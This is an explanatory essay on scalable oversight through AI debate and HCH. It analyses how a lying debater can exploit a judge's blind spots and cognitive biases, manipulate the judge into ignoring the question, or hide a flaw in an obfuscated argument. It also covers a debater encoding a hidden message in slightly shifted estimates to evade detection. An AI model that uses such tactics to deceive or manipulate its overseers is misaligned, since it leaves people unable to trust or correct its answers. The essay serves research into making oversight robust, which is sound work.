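Honest debaters gain most when the trees are short. If each tree had 10,000 claims instead of 1,000, it would contain a blind spot 63 percent of the time, and Alice would get stuck about 25 percent of the time even with three trees to choose from. A liar's chances depend on how many false arguments there are to search. A liar who can try only a hundred would succeed about 1 percent of the time, while one who can try about 7,000 would succeed 50 percent of the time, so the danger grows as debaters get better at searching, even if the judge stays the same. Ideal debaters search every argument, and there are usually many more ways to get a long argument wrong than to get it right. Against a judge with fixed blind spots, I therefore expect the liar's advantage to outweigh the honest debater's in the ideal game.

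That expectation assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to be correlated. If Alice's three trees share a premise that the judge rejects, they are no better than one tree.

When the judge's errors are clustered, the liar is also less likely to succeed. Suppose claims come in groups of 100 similar ones, and the judge misjudges every claim in one group out of 10,000. The error rate per claim is still one in 10,000. But if the liar's 100,000 false claims fall into 1,000 groups, the chance that at least one fools the judge drops to 9.5 percent. HCH also does better, since a tree of 1,000 claims in ten groups fails only 0.1 percent of the time.

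But a cluster can be easy to find. A liar who knows that the judge trusts technical language doesn't need to search 100,000 arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 369 human judges in which tricks such as jargon, logical fallacies or padding shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

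Different judges can also make the same mistakes. If three judges err independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100 million, and the liar with 100,000 arguments wins only 0.3 percent of the time. Voting doesn't lower the error rate if all three judges have the same blind spots.

### The case that an opponent helps

The toy model treats the judge's reaction to a claim as final, whereas in a real debate the opponent can explain what is wrong with it. Abram Demski gives the example of an AI that helps plan a travelling salesman's route. The human checks the length of each proposed route, but approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful". An AI that only has to please the human will learn to use these words. In a debate, an opponent can point out that the route is too long, and Demski assumes that people can correct such errors if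 someone explains them well enough.

His general assumption is that every bad argument, including one offered as a defeater, has a defeater. On this view, the later rounds of a debate mainly undo damage from the first round. Demski suggested to Shah that this error correction might use up the extra power that debate has according to the PSPACE theorem.

The word "every" is essential because an ideal liar needs only one bad argument without a defeater. Suppose a good explanation removes 99 percent of the judge's blind spots, so that only one false claim in a million fools the judge. A liar with 100,000 arguments still wins 9.5 percent of the time, and one with ten million wins almost always.

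Demski built on an idea from Stuart Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). A hellworld is a world that is terrible by our own values, although it may look attractive. Armstrong first argues that some hellworlds may be indescribable, because anyone can describe only so many things to us and there is no reason why the worlds beyond that limit should all be good.

He then imagines a trustworthy AI that understands such a world and always speaks in a way that increases our understanding. Our values come from us by some procedure, however complicated, so the AI could at least name the value that the world violates and say which part of the procedure led to that value. If nobody could give us even that summary, it is hard to see how the world could violate our values at all.

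A commenter objected that he knows some works of art are bad but can't explain why in formal language. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared. Clear counterexamples are difficult to find, because describing an "indescribable hellworld" shows that it isn't indescribable. A long explanation might also change the listener's values, since few people would value exactly the same things after a ten-year lecture.

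Even if Armstrong is right, a summary may not be enough to win a debate. "You would hate this world if you thought about it for a century" could be true, and a sensible judge could still doubt it. Armstrong's AI is trustworthy, but the judge in a debate hears from two AIs competing to win, one of which says the world is wonderful. Armstrong was very sceptical that we can build trustworthy AIs, and thought that if we could, we would probably have solved the larger problem already. Demski assumes more than Armstrong's argument supports, because the explanation has to exist and also convince a judge who has heard the best possible reply.

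### Belief bias and other weaknesses an opponent can use

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether we already believe its conclusion, instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. For example, she might say that a fair coin is due to land tails after five heads in a row. Bob's reply relies on the premise that each flip is independent of the earlier ones. Both debaters know this, but the judge may not accept it, and Bob then has to defend the premise before he can use it to rebut Alice.

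Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Take a majority vote of several judges.
- Give more weight to better judges. In one study they cite, cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to belief bias.
- Change the instructions. People can score higher on science tests when the questions ask what scientists know and not what the test-taker believes.
- Train the judges.
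- Use debate only for questions on which people judge well.

The evidence on other influences is less clear. Some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and another didn't. Ideal debaters would also try to influence the bias. Their efforts help if a judge's bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and hurt otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about human judges.

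Debates stay short because a debater only has to refute one of the opponent's points, and the judge is then supposed to count the whole argument as refuted. People may find this rule hard to follow. Suppose Bob makes a moving point and a dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one is misleading. Under the rule she should win, but the judge may still be thinking about the moving point.

The rule creates a different problem when an answer depends on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack only points stated too confidently. In the online discussion of their paper, the researcher Wei Dai replied that an honest debater with limited time will still be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others. Bob can pick half the points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the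 one where Alice turns out to be most overconfident. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

The problem remained open in 2026. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

An even more extreme worry is that a debater could take control of the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so short statements would give Bob time to warn the judge. Wei Dai asked how we could know that Bob would always recognise the attack and find a convincing warning in time. A judge who is vulnerable to conspiracy theories might be at risk only when the question is about history or current events, so tests on other questions would miss the vulnerability. Christiano answered that he wasn't convinced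 by debate as a defence against such attacks either. He thought short statements helped but didn't solve the problem.

### A judge who rewards something other than the answer

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman describes a failure that doesn't require the judge to believe anything false. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and then argues that the world will be better off if the judge declares him the winner.

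The instructions tell the judge to pick the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares about consequences can choose between following them and doing a great deal of good. Ideal debaters nearly always have something extremely valuable to say, and it will rarely relate to the question. If answers have a limited length, every word about the question takes up space that a debater could use for something more important. Collman concludes that ideal debaters will usually ignore the question. He was more than 99 percent confident that this is a problem for optimal play with such a judge, but less sure how much it would matter in practice.

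One objection is that the judge can use Bob's plan and still declare Alice the winner. Collman replies that the verdict also trains the debaters. He compares the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked what time to have lunch. If Alice says "one o'clock" and Bob says "there's a fire", the judge will want to encourage more answers like Bob's.

Another objection is that there's no hurry, since the judge could follow the rules now and ask for the plan tomorrow. Collman thinks an able debater could argue persuasively for haste. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars out of our reach every second, and the expected losses from catastrophic risks are far larger.

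A commenter objected that a judge who rewards Bob has either made no mistake, because rewarding Bob really is better, or has been manipulated, which is a problem we already knew about. Collman agreed that the harm comes from manipulation, but argued that the good cases make the bad ones harder to spot, because we can't treat an ignored question as a warning sign if a well-behaved system often ignores the question too.

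Collman considered several fixes:

- The designers could throw away the answers from debates that a human judges, and show users only answers from debates that an AI judges. But Bob can still argue about the training signal.
- They could choose a judge who always follows rules. But Bob may talk the judge out of it, and we might not want to rely on the values of someone who discusses lunch in a burning building.
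- They could allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Collman thought that this would work in practice, but that it would make the system much less useful.

The argument is weaker for debate as a thought experiment than for debate as a training method. If the judge knows that the verdict won't train anyone, the judge has nothing to gain from rewarding Bob. Collman also expected debaters who knew that training was over to go back to answering questions. The ideal verdict therefore depends partly on what the judge thinks it will be used for.

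Collman expected related problems in HCH but found them less clear-cut. A copy asked to calculate 80 × 20 could decide that the reader needs to hear something more important, and the reader might well agree, since they are the same person. But no copy gains anything by winning the reader's attention, so there is less pressure to find an irresistible distraction.

### Mistakes inside HCH

In Christiano's ten-level tree, about 1.1 billion people each do one day's work. If one in 10,000 made a mistake, the tree would contain about 110,000 mistakes. Voting works very well against such slips. Suppose everybody puts each of their ten questions to three copies and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only about 3 times in 100 million, so mistakes no longer build up from level to level. The final answer is wrong about 0.01 percent of the time, hardly more often than the person at the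 top makes a slip. The tree needs about 18,000 times as many people, but HCH has no limit on the number of people it can use.

Voting doesn't correct blind spots, because the copies are all the same person. Three identical copies who get the same question in the same state of mind will even make the same slip. Chen and colleagues mention rephrasing the question as a way to make human answers more reliable, and this could help a little, since some mistakes depend on the wording. A panel of different judges in a debate could have different blind spots. HCH could get the same benefit if the tree contained different people, but then it would no longer consist of copies of one human.

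Mistakes can also spread through persuasion. A copy who works on a question about ethics for a day might arrive at a clever but terrible argument and send it up the tree. The copy who reads it has the same weaknesses as the writer, so an argument that fooled the writer will probably fool the reader too. A harmful message can reach the top this way even if no copy means any harm. The extreme case is the brainwashing answer that cousin_it described in the comments on Christiano's post.

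Christiano has worked on this problem as security amplification, which means building a team of fallible agents that is harder to mislead than any one of them. One approach is to break a risky text into small pieces so that no copy reads enough to be misled, but this also prevents any copy from reading enough to appreciate a good argument. Weak HCH already limits how much text a copy sees, though a page is long enough to contain a persuasive mistake.

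His work on universality concerns a different limit. Roughly, a team is universal if it can come to understand whatever the AI it oversees understands, so that the AI can't act on knowledge that the team lacks. If a tree of people falls short of this, it has blind spots that adding more copies won't remove. Both ideas describe what HCH would have to achieve, but neither comes with a proof that a tree of actual people achieves it.

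### Does HCH need an opponent to go wrong?

In the toy model, the liar wins by searching for blind spots. HCH has no liar, but its mistakes are scattered at random only if nobody in the tree searches for anything.

Christiano described a simple way for a tree to search. A person given a task asks two copies of themselves to solve the same task and a third to make up a random solution, then has all three solutions evaluated and keeps the best. Every copy asked to solve the task does the same, so the tree tries an enormous number of solutions. Christiano called this way of breaking down the task "dangerous in the same way that RL [reinforcement learning] is dangerous".

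In a toy model, one random solution in a million is good, and people wrongly approve one bad solution in 10,000. Among a million solutions, they will approve the good one and about 100 bad ones. If the tree returns any solution that people approve, it will be bad 99 percent of the time. This happens even though nobody tries to deceive them, because such a large set of solutions includes some that people misjudge.

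The people in the tree could defend themselves by asking other copies what is wrong with each solution. HCH would then contain something like a debate, and Demski's assumption would help here too. But a copy has to find the defeater without the abilities of an ideal debater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges who get no help from advocates. These judges try to work out the answer themselves, and sometimes reject a correct one because they derived a wrong rule.

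In practice, amplification may involve an optimizer as well. The simplest version learns by imitation, which seems safer than learning to win. But Christiano expected that exact imitation would often be harder than the task itself, and an approximate copy may not work. A robot that roughly imitates someone picking up a glass may well miss the glass. He therefore expected to add reinforcement learning. In the version he described, the AI gives two answers, a human picks the better one with the AI's help, and the AI learns to give answers that humans pick. Such an AI has the same incentive as a debater to find the human's blind spots.

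Irving agreed that amplification seemed less adversarial than debate, but said that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely on this. If amplification is safe only because it learns by imitation, there may still be bad models that get a perfect score in training, and we are just hoping that training won't produce them. A stronger argument would show that bad models get worse scores. Irving and colleagues also think that the two methods make similar assumptions about people. Both assume that it is harder to lie than to counter a lie, whether by arguing against it, as in debate, or by asking questions that expose it, as in amplification.

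### Systematic human error

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) addressed human error in a 2025 safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an AI that is trained by debate and does AI research inside a company. The institute compares debate with an imaginary process called M, which works out every argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about every branch. M would take too much computation to run, so debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with less.

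Like HCH, M works through all the branches, so a perfect debate that reproduces M also reproduces any errors in M. The safety case therefore needs separate claims that debate matches M and that M is nearly always right. The second claim depends partly on the judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the paper version, assumes that random errors "wash out over the course of training" and treats only systematic ones as a concern, for example when a claim plays on people's emotions.

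To show that systematic errors are rare, researchers could hold trial debates in fields like mathematics, where they can check the judges' decisions. But people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly elsewhere, and nobody can test for a bias they don't know about. UK AISI expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. It excluded questions that involve value judgements.

Leaving them out may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research is itself full of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in overseeing AI.

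In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a rule for cases where people have blind spots but we don't know where they are. He assumes people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human's answers to questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers.

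Suppose there are ten million possible claims and ε is 1 in 10,000. Bob can then overrule 1,000 answers. This defeats the liar with 100,000 arguments, because people are wrong about at most 1,000 claims and Bob can correct them all. Honest Alice's three trees protected her against random blind spots, but Bob can now spoil all three by overruling one answer in each. She would need more than 1,000 trees with no claims in common. The rule makes it much harder to win with a false answer, but it also rejects many true ones.

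Irving also points out that the fraction depends on which questions we count. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet, but debaters might learn to end every debate on a kind of question that people normally never meet. All of these questions could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong, so a low error rate on everyday questions doesn't make the debate safe.

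Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no answer to check against. He also suspected that few arguments would survive the rule. For example, if the question is whether a particular program ever stops, only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant, and Bob could overrule every relevant one. Irving replied that giving experts more time sometimes produces better answers to compare against. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

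Wei Dai's deeper objection was that debate may confront people with questions unlike any they have considered before. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and often goes wrong. They accept bad arguments and are then hard to dissuade. He doubted that people could do philosophy well under much pressure from an AI that is trying to win.

Irving was more hopeful and compared our philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large range of cases. Wei Dai replied that we can't say exactly where our philosophical theories are right, and that it would be disastrous to build an AI that used Newtonian physics to settle every question about physics, especially with an adversary around. Irving answered that physicists began to see the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had a better theory. Debaters might likewise show that a question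 lies beyond the limits of a philosophical theory, and the system could then decline to answer. He conceded that this would fail if only perfect answers were good enough.

The objection also applies to HCH. Its copies would face unfamiliar questions, and a copy with one day to think has less time for philosophy than most philosophers do. But nobody would choose the questions to confuse the copies.

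## Proofs for debaters with limited computation

Even if the judge never made a mistake, debate would need Bob to be able to find any flaw in what Alice says. The ideal Bob always can, because optimal play assumes he has unlimited computation. Beth Barnes, in an interview with Filan (2021), called this "a totally unreasonable assumption". She expected AI models to have clever tricks for some problems that look intractable to people, but not for every problem in NEXP.

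Bob's limited computation matters because the judge accepts every claim Bob leaves unchallenged, which is reasonable only if Bob would have noticed a false one.

### One false step in a million

Suppose Alice claims that 1,621,818,946,127 is prime. It equals 104,729 × 15,485,863, but neither debater knows these factors. A standard test shows after about 40 squarings that the number is composite, but doesn't reveal a divisor. Both debaters have run the test, so both know that Alice is wrong.

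Alice argues for her claim anyway. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is about 1.27 million. So she says that 2 doesn't divide the number, that 3 doesn't, and so on up to 1,273,506. Only one of these 1,273,505 steps is false, and a person can check any of them with one long division.

- In HCH, each step goes to a different copy. The copy who gets 104,729 finds no remainder, and the person at the top learns that the number isn't prime.
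- An ideal Bob points to 104,729. The judge does one division and Alice loses.
- A real Bob who has time for 1,000 divisions has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false step. If he points to a step at random, the judge will almost certainly find that it is correct and side with Alice.

A laptop can factor this number in an instant, but the same argument works for numbers that no computer can factor. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. They call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know its conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaw is, and the argument is too large to search.

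Bob could instead present the quick test, with a proof that it works. But Alice can then make the same complaint about his proof, that it contains a mistake she can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in Alice's. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since Bob's proof is short and he might convince the judge that a mistake in it would be easy to find. They worry about questions for which the honest argument is also long.

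### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that lets Alice defend any false statement F without a hard problem from number theory. She picks a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and makes two claims: "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

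Alice defends whichever claim Bob disputes in the same way, with a new statement in place of A. After 20 rounds, the full argument has 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, and exactly one is false. To reach it, Bob has to be right about 20 statements in a row. His chance of doing so is about one in a million if he guesses, and 12 percent if he is right 90 percent of the time. Alice has to think of only 20 statements, one for each round.

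One reader of the post suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument looks obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may correctly sense that an argument is needlessly messy but be unable to prove it to someone who knows no physics.

Debaters with limited computation have trouble defending knowledge learned from many examples, even when nobody is lying. Suppose an AI has learned from thousands of physics problems that arguments about energy usually work better than arguments about forces. In an ideal debate, it could claim that this held in both the first and second halves of its training data, and its opponent could choose which half to dispute. A real system won't remember its training data in enough detail to argue this way.

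Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. In complexity terms, if the debaters run in polynomial time, debate reaches only MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify using random numbers. With that much computation, the debaters could write out the whole proof, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

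Barnes told Filan that they hadn't shown this firmly enough for other people to have to believe it, but that she felt pessimistic.

### Why amplification has the same problem

HCH's copies can check every step, so obfuscation doesn't defeat it. Obfuscation does affect amplification, where a trained model answers the subquestions and nobody runs the tree. In a comment on the post, Barnes said that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition with questions the model doesn't know how to answer. We can't always distinguish a decomposition like this that gives a wrong answer from a good one that gives a right answer without unpacking the entire tree.

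For example, someone using amplification might divide the possible divisors of our 13-digit number into 1,000 ranges and ask the model whether each contains a divisor. The model can't tell, so it gives the more likely answer, "no", every time. That is correct for 999 of the ranges, but the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The model may even have the result of the quick test, which shows that the number isn't prime, but the person never asked about that.

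A system trained by amplification can miss HCH's answer for the same reason that trained debaters can miss the ideal verdict. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscation as a possible "quantitative limitation for both IDA [amplification] and Debate".

### Making Alice write everything down

Alice can't hide a flaw in an unexplored branch if she has to write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, builds a protocol on this idea. The protocol starts with instructions that a machine could follow, doing the routine steps itself and asking a person whenever a step needs judgement. Suppose following them would take T steps.

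Alice writes out all T steps and predicts the person's answers as she goes. As in the debate over a written-out calculation, Bob disputes one step and the judge checks only that step. Unlike in that debate, if the step involves a judgement, the judge asks a real person.

Honest debaters need time roughly proportional to T log T. They always win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because an honest Bob can redo every step. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. In our example, Alice would have to write down 1,273,505 remainders, and Bob would have time to check them all.

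The guarantee assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements and can get through the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, points out that this form can be infeasibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For example, if the number of steps in the human version were the square of the number in the AI's version, a million steps of AI reasoning would become a trillion. The post gives this problem as the reason for returning to debates that explore only part of an argument.

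People also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper has a version of the protocol that uses probabilities. Suppose the instructions are to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

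Small errors in such estimates can add up. If a computation has a million steps and each estimate is off by one in a million, the final result may be completely different. The theorem therefore requires that an error in the estimates changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times the size of the error. The number of human judgements depends on K and not on T. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give a sample of about 20 million judgements, which is presumably far more than a practical version could use.

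This theorem guarantees the correct output of a specified human-and-machine computation, which can be an HCH tree. For Christiano's ten-level tree, Alice would write out the work of all 1.1 billion copies, Bob would check it, and a real person would repeat one copy's day of work. If people's answers are consistent and the debaters can predict them, the verdict is the same as the tree's answer. But the debaters must be able to simulate the entire tree, so the protocol saves human work and not computation.

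The paper also lets Alice propose a solution and write her own argument for it. The correct verdict is then "yes" whenever there is an argument that the person would approve at every step. This is closer to an ideal debate than to HCH, because Alice can search for the argument. If the person would wrongly approve every step of a false argument, the resulting "yes" therefore counts as correct under the theorem. The paper leaves such human errors as an open problem.

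### Making Bob give odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single path. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and says how the subclaims depend on one another. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

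Suppose Alice divides the possible divisors of our 13-digit number into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the divisor, and claims that none of them does. Bob knows that exactly one range contains it, but not which. He gives each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If Alice bets that one of the claims is likelier than he says, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since she can't find the divisor either, her average gain is

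0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Under the original rules, Alice wins if nobody can find the flaw in her argument. Under these rules, that earns her nothing, because she has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong.

A dishonest Bob can try the same trick on a true argument. If none of the ten ranges contains a divisor, he can still give each claim 90 percent and insist that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. To compensate, the stakes rise by a factor ρ at each level down. With ρ = 10, Alice's small gain on a subclaim is worth as much as a large gain one level up, but with ρ = 4 it is worth less.

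Honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is stable enough for the chosen ρ. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whatever the connection between the errors. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ has to be 10. Now suppose the conclusion is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. The drug loses its majority only if at least 10 of those 40 studies are wrong. The errors can be arranged so that this always happens while each supporting study has only a 25 percent chance of being wrong, so ρ has to be 4.

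If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subquestion in it, she can guarantee an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. If she gives wrong answers, some Bob can keep her average score from them close to zero, even if her argument is unstable. So stability is needed only for accepting true arguments. A trainer can tell from Alice's average score whether training has worked.

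The guarantee for Bob is weaker. The proof constructs his strategy after Alice has chosen hers, by playing her against herself many times, and his strategy works on average over a set of questions. This arrangement is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

Bob also needs more computation than Alice. The paper's bound on his work includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. His work also grows with the inverse square of the margin he has to achieve, or roughly as ρ²ᵈ, while the full tree grows as qᵈ. The bound therefore implies a saving only if q is larger than ρ², and only for very deep trees.

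The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 revision.

The theorem guarantees the answer of a tree with human judgements at the bottom, for most questions and only where a stable argument exists. The result can differ from the ideal verdict of an ordinary debate. An ideal Bob can find a single false step in an argument of any length, so ordinary debate can safely accept a true argument with a million essential steps, but prover-estimator debate with a small ρ will reject it. In prover-estimator debate, Bob also never makes a case of his own. UK AISI lists restoring counterarguments without also restoring obfuscation as an open problem.

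### Checking where a mistake would matter

Li and colleagues remove the odds and let Bob choose the subclaim again. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. Bob only has to work out which mistakes would overturn her conclusion, without knowing whether she is right about any of the subclaims.

He does this by giving each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. If B is any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion, the weights in B must add up to at least 1. Subject to that condition, he makes the total weight as small as possible:

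sensitivity = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every such set B

In the drug example, he can give each of the 40 supporting studies a weight of 1/10, since it takes ten mistakes to overturn the majority. The weights add up to 4. If Alice had claimed that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 would then need a weight of 1, so the sensitivity would be 50, the same as the ρ that prover-estimator debate would require.

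If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ set in advance, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues from there. If Alice is lying about the 60 studies, at least 10 of the 40 are false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, and repeating the debate about 4,700 times gives a 99 percent chance of catching a lying Alice. An honest Alice who can find an argument within the limit and answer its subquestions never loses.

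In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average.

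But the protocol still can't distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one with the same structure. Alice's argument about the 13-digit number has a sensitivity of 1,273,505, because one mistake anywhere would overturn it, so Bob objects and she loses. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice who listed all the divisions would lose the same way and have to find a different proof.

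Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols can't do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρᵈ times, including the judgements that Bob predicts for himself. The robust computations for which Chen and colleagues use a single AI are limited in a similar way. If the result can tolerate errors in 1 percent of the judgements, its sensitivity is at most about 100.

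Using more of what Bob knows might get around the limit. This protocol requires him to understand only the structure of Alice's argument, but in practice he may be a copy of the same model as Alice and able to solve the problems she can.

Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol ensures that the verdict matches the output of a tree with human judgements at the bottom, but Alice chooses the tree. A person in HCH might never think of her decomposition, or might choose one that doesn't help answer the question. The debate's verdict is then correct while HCH's answer is wrong. If the person splits the question correctly, the verdict and HCH's answer agree.

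### How much a person has to read

The logarithmic bound on the judge's reading, from *Debate is efficient with your time*, assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, so for questions of n bits, debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length.

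A counting argument proves that so little reading can't take the judge beyond this class. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, deciding after each where to look next, could look at fewer than 2^ℓ places in total. If ℓ is proportional to log n, this number is polynomial in n, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do and serve as the hint.

The same count gives a minimum number of bits that the judge must read. When the question is again whether an odd number of 1,024 switches are on, every switch can change the answer, so the judge must be able to reach all of them. A judge who reads ten bits can reach at most 1,023 places, so the judge must read at least eleven. If the judge may choose at random where to look and may sometimes be wrong, the judge must still read at least seven. In a debate over a written-out calculation, the judge needs to read about 13.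 An HCH tree that splits the switches in half at each level uses 2,047 people, 1,024 to look at the switches and 1,023 to combine the replies.

In Christiano's ten-level tree, Bob could identify any one of the 1.1 billion people with 31 bits, but the judge would then have to examine that person's work, which might be a day's worth. The number of bits read is therefore a different measure from the number of human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many judgements a debate needs when its steps depend on human values.

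We can compare the number of human judgements directly for a tree with five levels of splitting, 60 subclaims at each split and a sensitivity of 4, assuming people answer consistently. The tree has about 778 million claims at the bottom.

| Method | Human judgements | How it finds a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit HCH tree | About 791 million | People work through every claim |
| Ideal debate | 1 | Bob already knows where it is |
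| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Bob checks the whole written argument |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | About 4,700 for 99 percent confidence | Bob samples claims that could change the answer |

The logarithmic bound guarantees the ideal verdict when the judge follows a rule we chose to suit the problem, so the judge's reading time need not prevent a debate from reaching that verdict. But the bound doesn't help Bob if he can't find the false step, because 31 bits are enough to point to a mistake only if he knows where it is.

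### A correct verdict with a hidden message

Even if honesty is the best way to win, a debater may have many honest ways to do it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The verdict is correct, but she has also influenced what the judge believes about the owners, which was not the subject of the debate.

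Holland and colleagues study this in the doubly-efficient protocol with probabilities. Alice wants to reveal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, so she makes all her estimates slightly too high if the answer is "yes" and slightly too low if it is "no". With K = 1, the judge rejects an estimate only if it seems off by at least 1/600. Alice can shift each estimate by almost 1/2,400 with hardly any effect on her chance of winning.

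A single shift reveals almost nothing, but the information builds up. The paper's lower bound on this information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to reveal. For shifts of 1/2,400, this takes about 5.8 million steps. The calculation measures what someone could learn from the transcript, but the judge may never notice the message.

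The debate's verdict can still match both the ideal verdict and HCH's answer in this case. Those standards apply only to the answer, and Alice uses her freedom in how she argues for it.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob complain about the average error over many recent steps. A window of 256 steps is enough to detect shifts of 1/2,400. Honest Alice still wins at least 60 percent of the time when her claim is true, but an Alice who shifts her estimates this way wins less than 1 percent of the time. The judge must do more work to check the longer window. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they studied. A debater who alternated high and low estimates in a coded pattern could presumably keep the average error near zero.

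## Experiments with people and with language models

No experiment can run either ideal, but experiments can test the assumptions behind them on a small scale. Debate assumes that a judge decides better after hearing opposing arguments. HCH assumes that people, or models in their place, can answer a hard question better by splitting it into parts than by tackling it whole. Researchers have tested the assumption about debate far more often.

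### Hidden pictures and hidden stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, when language models were still too weak to debate in words. They used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters who saw the whole picture each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. Irving told Quanta Magazine that his team had been looking for ways to break questions into smaller ones, and that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

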